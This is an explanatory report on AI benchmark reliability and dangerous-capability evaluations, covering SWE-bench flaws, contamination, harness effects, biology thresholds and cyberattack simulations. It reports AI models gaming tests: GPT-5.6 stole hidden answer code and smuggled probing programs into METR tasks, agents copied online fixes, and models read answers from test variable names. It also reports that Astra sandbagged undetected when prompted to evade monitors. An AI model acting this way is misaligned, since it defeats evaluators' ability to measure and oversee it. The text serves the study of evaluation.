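|---|---|---|
| New version right | 370 | 40 |
| New version wrong | 30 | 60 |

The versions differ on 70 questions. Give each question a 1 if only the new version got it right, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.02, which is the two-point lead, and its standard error is

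$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{70/500 - 0.02^2}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

The interval is now narrower (−1.3 to +5.3 points) but still includes zero. The new version may well be better, but the results on these 500 questions don't establish that.

The conclusion would change if the new version had solved everything the old one did and ten more. The interval would then run from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the improvement would be statistically significant. Someone who sees only "80%" and "82%" can't tell these two cases apart. Miller encourages developers to report the difference between two models together with its paired standard error, which would let readers distinguish the cases.

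His sample-size formula shows how many questions the first case would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement,

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.14}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the five best coding models score within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of six or seven tasks out of 500. Most of the scores in that collection come from the companies that built the models. Even if every score is accurate, the order of those five models is almost no evidence of which is the best programmer.

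Related questions make a benchmark score less precise than the same number of unrelated questions would. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Asking each question several times helps somewhat, because it averages out the model's randomness. In his example, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

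Miller, who works at Anthropic, also gives an invented example in which one model leads on two of three tests, but both leads are within the noise. The other model's lead on the third test, which has 5,000 questions, is larger than the noise, so a buyer who only counted wins would have picked the wrong model.

An error bar on a benchmark score measures only the random variation that comes from sampling tasks. If a fifth of the tasks are broken, or the model has already seen the answers, adding more tasks of the same kind will narrow the error bar without correcting the score.

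### Whether the tasks measure what the name promises

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have to show that their questionnaires measure them reasonably well.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. It distinguishes between the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the tasks it uses and the rule for scoring them. In GSM8K, for instance, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and the rule is that the final answer must match the key exactly. A benchmark can be weak because its tasks don't test the ability well or because its scoring rule doesn't measure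 success on the tasks well.

About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. More than a quarter used at least some questions because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers in a real engineering problem.

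These figures describe how researchers design and report benchmarks, and a test may be good even if its paper fails to justify it. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The low share of real-world tasks is still hard to dismiss because it describes the tests themselves.

If a test is valid, its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. Amin's figures show why it is needed. Across 34 models, scores on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have a correlation of 0.72, so about half the variation in their scores is shared. Perhaps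 the same general ability drives both, or newer models have had more training of every kind. Either way, a coding score partly measures something broader than coding, and some safety benchmarks also partly measure general ability.

A valid test can also be too narrow for a release decision. SWE-bench gives the model a written bug report and an existing codebase. A programmer often has to ask what the customer meant, or persuade the customer that a requested feature is a bad idea. According to Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people and systems interact. Randomised trials with users can measure this interaction.

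### Tasks with wrong answers

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

In most of the flawed tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the tests checked for work beyond the task description. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

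The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones its model found hard. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a programmer who did exactly what each report asked would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, so lack of skill could explain little of the gap to 100%.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

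OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the figure at 249, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's separate audit of the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were lax enough to pass incomplete repairs.

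The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 27.4% of its tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes. To pass other broken tasks, a model would have had to meet requirements found only in the hidden tests, either by guessing or through prior exposure to them.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since faulty tests would excuse its models' failures. The published examples are convincing, though, and anyone can look them up in the public projects. A more serious weakness is that the first audit covered only tasks the model often failed. An audit like this will find tests that are too strict but miss most that are too lenient, so corrections based on it tend to raise scores.

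Mathematics problems written specially for a benchmark can contain errors, as can problems drawn from bug reports. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

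Correcting the errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch's posts. This makes sense if the errors affected every model about equally. A developer using the faulty set to choose between two versions of a model would probably have chosen correctly. But the faulty set would have understated how much research mathematics a model could do, which is what matters when a policy requires a company to add safeguards at a set level of ability.

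### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, often with solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from popular public projects, which publish the actual fix alongside the bug report.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to draw out details that could only have come from earlier exposure to the task. All three produced such details. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the repair, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't mention, and the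 model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

This is strong evidence that models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. Removing the tasks a model can recite isn't enough to measure the gain, because the model might have solved some of them anyway.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure how much models gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from having seen its questions in training. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the versions that referred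 to things indirectly.

The drop fits the idea that models had partly memorised the wording, but the study is too weak to establish how large the drop is. It has about 17 questions per subject, the models are old, and another table of the same results gives an average drop of 11.5 points. GPT-4o may also have made some questions harder or less clear. The study reports signs of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions, but it counts every case in which a model correctly filled in a missing word, which a good reader can often do from the rest of the sentence.

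Agents with access to tools can also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the repair from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading manuals, as programmers do. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already stopped using the benchmark after catching some models copying this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

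A programmer who finds and uses an existing repair at work has done the job well. But most customers' bugs don't have a repair online, so the score overstates how well the agent will do on them.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's collection of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

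The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so the model has to rely on them to know what it has already tried. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The model scored better with the Provider Adapter, and the run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model repeated less work.

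TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI enabled settings that kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

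Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they have different uses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%, and it is still a very large improvement. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% and so credited the model with gains that came from the harness. The 99.9% result, obtained with the adapter, is more useful to a company that plans to build a product with the same settings.

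When deciding whether to release a system, a developer should benchmark it in the harness that customers will get. A customer who builds a simpler harness shouldn't expect the advertised score.

### Testing one version and releasing another

A published score may not even belong to the model that is released. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the second highest on the leaderboard. LMArena is a public website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. But the rating was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

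LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The version Meta released ranked around 32nd when the site tested it. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, so the claim was not strictly false, but it was useless to anyone deciding whether to build on the downloadable model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. Private testing inflates ratings even if each test is fair. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good models and publishes only the best result. That result will on average be about two standard errors above the true rating. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the company gains about 20 points by luck. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions and argued that it isn't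 unfair if one company chooses to submit more tests than another. That may be right about access, but readers still need to know how many results a company left unpublished.

The same thing can happen without an outside leaderboard. A developer that trains ten candidate versions, picks the one with the highest benchmark score and then publishes that score has selected partly for luck. The developer can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the version and another to measure the score it reports.

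### What better design could fix

Benchmarks are still useful despite these limits, because they cost less than a study of real users and developers can repeat them on every new version of a model, which few other methods allow. They have become more expensive, however. A researcher could once run the standard tests on a laptop in a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and also used 20,000 hours on specialised chips.

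Benchmark scores are also harder to dispute than impressions. An engineer who feels that a new model is better at coding may be reacting to its confident tone. The audits described above support the use of benchmarks, since auditors could find the errors only because the tasks and grading rules were fixed and written down. But people can also give scores too much weight. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it had to roll back, the company's measurements looked good, but some of its expert testers correctly felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

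Better design could answer several of the objections. Benchmark builders can include more questions and pay experts to write tasks from scratch and check the graders, and AI systems now read code and proofs well enough to help. Developers can report paired standard errors. Testers can block the model's access to the project history and report the harness and exact model version they used. None of this requires new science, and most of it costs little compared with training a model.

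Contamination is harder to fix. Benchmark builders can keep the tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in training data, but then outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes and have to trust the builders. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and errors remained in 42% of them until Epoch's own review. Builders can also write new tasks regularly, but this is expensive and makes it harder to compare scores from different years. Bean and colleagues warn that even a secret test becomes somewhat less informative if developers keep using it, because they will tend to adopt whatever training methods raise the score.

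Even a perfect benchmark would have other limits. A fixed set of tasks can't include the uses people invent after release, or show what they will do with a wrong answer that looks right. It is also too small to find rare failures. By the rule of three, a system that passed all 500 tasks could still fail as often as about once in 170 similar tasks. An average score also hides the inconsistency that pass^k reveals.

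An ordinary benchmark score also counts all failures equally. Suppose two coding agents each solve 450 tasks out of 500. The first leaves the bug unfixed in the other 50, and a programmer has to fix it. The second does the same in 49 of them and deletes the customer's database in the last. Both score 90%. The benchmark's builders could subtract extra points for destructive actions, but somebody would have to decide how many repaired bugs make up for a lost database, and that depends on whose database it is and whether there is a backup.

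## What evaluations of dangerous capability show

Developers want high benchmark scores because they mean the model can do more useful work, but a high score on a capability evaluation, which looks for dangerous abilities, can keep the model from general release. Both may use the same tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the benchmark SWE-bench among the tests that indicate how far a model could act on its own.

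A product test measures how a system usually performs with the safeguards that customers will meet. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers remove those safeguards, give the model good tools and give weight to its best attempt. The measure that matters for an attacker is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that breaks into a practice network in 20% of attempts would make a poor product, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting in at least once.

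For several years, developers used these evaluations mainly as grounds for release. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that the companies implicitly relied on low scores, reasoning that a model that couldn't pass a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. This argument holds only while models fail the tests, and only if the tests would detect the ability in a model that had it.

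### From a path to harm to a threshold

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and what they would have to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to help someone follow one of them.

Many steps in making a weapon have little to do with AI, such as getting money, materials or a building. Experts look for the bottlenecks, the steps where most people would fail for lack of knowledge or skill that a model might supply. Testers usually can't test those steps directly, because that could mean making a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs the same skill. They get the best performance they can from the model on that task and compare it with a threshold, ideally one they set beforehand.

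OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows these steps for biology. OpenAI's "High" level applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company hypothesizes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks, especially knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. As proxies, it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, most of them about experiments that have gone wrong.

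| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four thresholds are scores that about four out of five experts would not beat. The fourth, 80% for unwritten know-how, is the score the experts would get as a group if they answered each question with their most common answer. If refusals count as successes, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

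The virology threshold looks low because a model or person gets credit for a question only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who tried the questions averaged 22.1%. Astra scores well above them, but a correct written answer doesn't give a novice the manual skill for laboratory work, and OpenAI says that studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

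### Comparing models, testing bottlenecks and simulating attacks

OpenAI's biology tests are what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. A developer can often avoid that work with a relative assessment, which compares the new model with a previously examined one using mostly automatic tests that take days. The developer can skip the bottleneck assessment if the new model is weaker than one that was safe to release without safeguards, or if it is about as strong as one that is safe with particular safeguards and will have the same safeguards.

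Evaluators sometimes judge a new model's risk by comparing it with earlier models. Before its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and escaping control. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement, so it judged the risk low. In July 2026, Anthropic similarly assessed that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model.

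Small gains add up, however. If each model is 10% more capable than the last, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as capable as the original, although no single gain was large enough to cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains without a deeper assessment only while a model is far from any threshold. It notes that some developers set a date or an amount of improvement that triggers a deeper assessment regardless.

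The most direct method is a threat simulation, which plays out a large part of an attack from start to finish. For biology, evaluators can give some novices a model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do at a safe version of the work. For cyberattacks, they can have the model work alone in a practice network.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

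AISI's older tests are separate puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, and no model had solved any before April 2025. On the network, a model also has to keep track of what it has found and connect many steps across several machines.

A simulation is still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI's network had no defenders and little of the security software that a large company might run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it network access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem for biology, where a study that supplies a laboratory, materials and a clear goal removes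 obstacles that a real attacker would face.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, can change the result as much as the choice of task. Testers may try different instructions, add software tools, let the model work longer, or run several copies together. In AISI's network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens.

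A model trained to decline dangerous requests will fail many tests that it could otherwise pass, and an attacker may be able to get around that training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a less restricted version of the model for testing only, sometimes with extra training in the field of concern. OpenAI used such versions, which it calls "helpful-only", for some of its tests on Astra.

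Where OpenAI tested the ordinary version, it counted each refusal as a success, to get an upper estimate of what the model could do. On the 60 questions about unwritten know-how, counting 16 refusals this way raised Astra's score from 63.3% (38 correct answers) to 90% (54 counted as successes). SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI on other biology questions, excludes refused questions from its calculation. Under that rule, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

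The threshold is 80%, so Astra falls short if refusals count as failures and passes under either of the other rules. Counting refusals as failures would be a mistake here, because the score would then reflect the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. Counting them all as successes can overstate that knowledge, since the model would surely have answered some of those questions incorrectly, but overstating it is better if the aim is to avoid missing a danger.

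How hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous capability depends on whom they are worried about. A teenager with a chatbot will mostly use tricks that circulate online, while a government can pay specialists to retrain a stolen model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to the attacker in the threat model. It also suggests a margin for later progress, because even a careful result can go out of date when people discover better ways to use the same model, as they often do within months of its release.

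### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a practice network, testers know it can do so, at least under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or a badly designed task. OpenAI says its results for Astra are a lower bound, and that more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability.

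Results on AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower, show how quickly a failed test can become outdated. The network represents an industrial site, where computers control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

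The rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. If both versions were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about one time in five. This hardly matters for judging danger, because the older version's 3 successes in 10 had already established the ability.

Ten failures would have established much less. The rule of three is too rough for so few attempts, but by the exact calculation, $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and an attacker who ran it 30 times would have a 96% chance of at least one success. More attempts would narrow the range, but each attempt at a long task is expensive.

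A test may also be a poor proxy for the capability it is meant to measure. OpenAI used to test whether a model could tell which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't told this. A program that picked one candidate at random would have been right 20% of the time. Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra is the stronger model, and its score is unlikely to mean that it knows less about proteins than a program that guesses at random. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of its models had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test software. Because the test could both understate and overstate a model's ability, a score of 0% would have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

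A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, though OpenAI saw this largely when testers told the model to evade its monitors. The finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but it makes an unexplained low score harder to trust. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

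Even an accurate negative result applies only to the model tested. The Frontier Model Forum points out that one model may be good at ideas and another at carrying them out, so an attacker could combine two models that each lack the dangerous capability on their own.

Successes can also mislead, though less often. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a past one it had memorised. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

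### What it means to rule a danger out

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, so many developers assume it might have the ability unless they can show otherwise. For example, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help towards biological weapons, so it released the model under stronger safeguards.

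OpenAI followed the same logic with Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early results were too strong to rule out its Critical level. Before it reached a firm finding on 1 September, it restricted the model's network access, extended monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter rules.

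In practice, developers don't require proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Nobody can prove a negative, so requiring proof could restrict every capable model forever. A relative assessment can be enough to rule out the danger for a weak model, and repeated failure on a test much easier than the real task is quite convincing evidence. Once a model passes the easy tests, a developer that wants to rule out the danger needs a harder one. The harder the test, the less the developer can infer from a failure about whether the model can do slightly easier tasks.

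A needless restriction deprives people of a useful tool, including programmers who would have used it to find and repair security flaws, while a missed danger may lead to irreversible harm. Deciding how much usefulness to give up for how much protection is a value judgment that test results cannot settle.

### The restrictions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members could look for flaws in their own systems before models of similar ability became widely available. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June.

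Anthropic then released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different filters. Fable 5 is available to the public, and its filters pass certain requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Mythos 5 is available to selected organisations and has some of the filters removed. The company said its safeguards were now robust enough for general release. The model still had the dangerous ability, so the case for releasing it now depended on the filters.

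Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and it released new versions of both models in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off.

Sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe. This is a reasonable warning against treating a test score as a forecast of harm, because harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, a target with weak defences, and safeguards that fail. But the argument gives little reason to doubt Mythos Preview's cyber ability, since it depends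 on the two models having similar scores.

The finding on Astra was based on public tests and long trials supervised by experts. OpenAI gave the model a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened, meaning that their makers had added defences against attack. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra first took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

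Irregular, an outside company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's result appears to conflict with OpenAI's on this point, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents at its highest setting, while Irregular worked without internet access. The two may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI was right to give its own result more weight, because a successful attack is stronger evidence that a capability exists than a failed attack is that it doesn't. Whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's successes amount to "many"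 systems is a judgment call, and OpenAI chose the cautious answer.

The release that followed in September had two tiers. Most customers got Astra with safeguards that block advanced cyberattack work. OpenAI gave the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate activity as misuse and stop it, including long tasks unrelated to security.

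Google made a similar choice with Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google gave the model to trusted cyber defenders first because of its skill in cybersecurity, and planned to widen access while it improved the safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google, in its own summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

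### One model, three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The model succeeds more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The measure matters for release because a model that could do weeks of research unaided might speed up the development of its own successors.

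Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tested the model on over 100 programming tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 obtained hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid a program inside a trial submission, and the program revealed information about the secret tests.

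METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester excludes those attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the tester's rule for counting cheating can change it substantially, especially when only a few tasks are long enough to affect the estimate.

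Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task as intended. This figure could be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to succeed without it. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding flaws in a test as skill at research. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

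OpenAI's rule for refusals in biology gives the model credit for anything it might have been able to do, so applying it here would favour the third row of the table. The rule produced a usable upper estimate for biology, but here it gives a number too large for the tasks to measure, so better data is needed even with cautious scoring.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI ability, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This relative assessment is plausible. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it. METR says this review didn't alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

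### When models pass the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation is more serious for tests of dangerous capability than for product benchmarks, because the developer loses its evidence that the model lacks the capability. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities would fail within a year.

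His forecast has turned out roughly right for cybersecurity. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to decide whether a model had reached High in that field. Two of the four biology tests in the table above may be close to saturation, and OpenAI is considering retiring them too. AISI expects practice networks without defences to become too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and plans to add active monitoring and incident response, though it has had little time to prepare. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the models it tested next were well ahead of even that trend.

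Harder tests need more demanding thresholds, and there is no obvious way to set them. For troubleshooting, OpenAI could compare Astra with working scientists. For its Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts develop new kinds of threat, it now uses four prediction tasks based largely on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI admits that three of these thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so they rest partly on informed opinion.

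Anthropic has the same difficulty with its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. It gave Opus 5 the same classification in July.

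*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a trial in which Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

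This could be seen as alarming because of the time saved, or as reassuring on feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company hasn't said what result would have changed its mind. The complaint is justified, because if a developer doesn't name that result beforehand, each new model can look like a modest step from the last, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer judged carefully or chose the conclusion that suited it.

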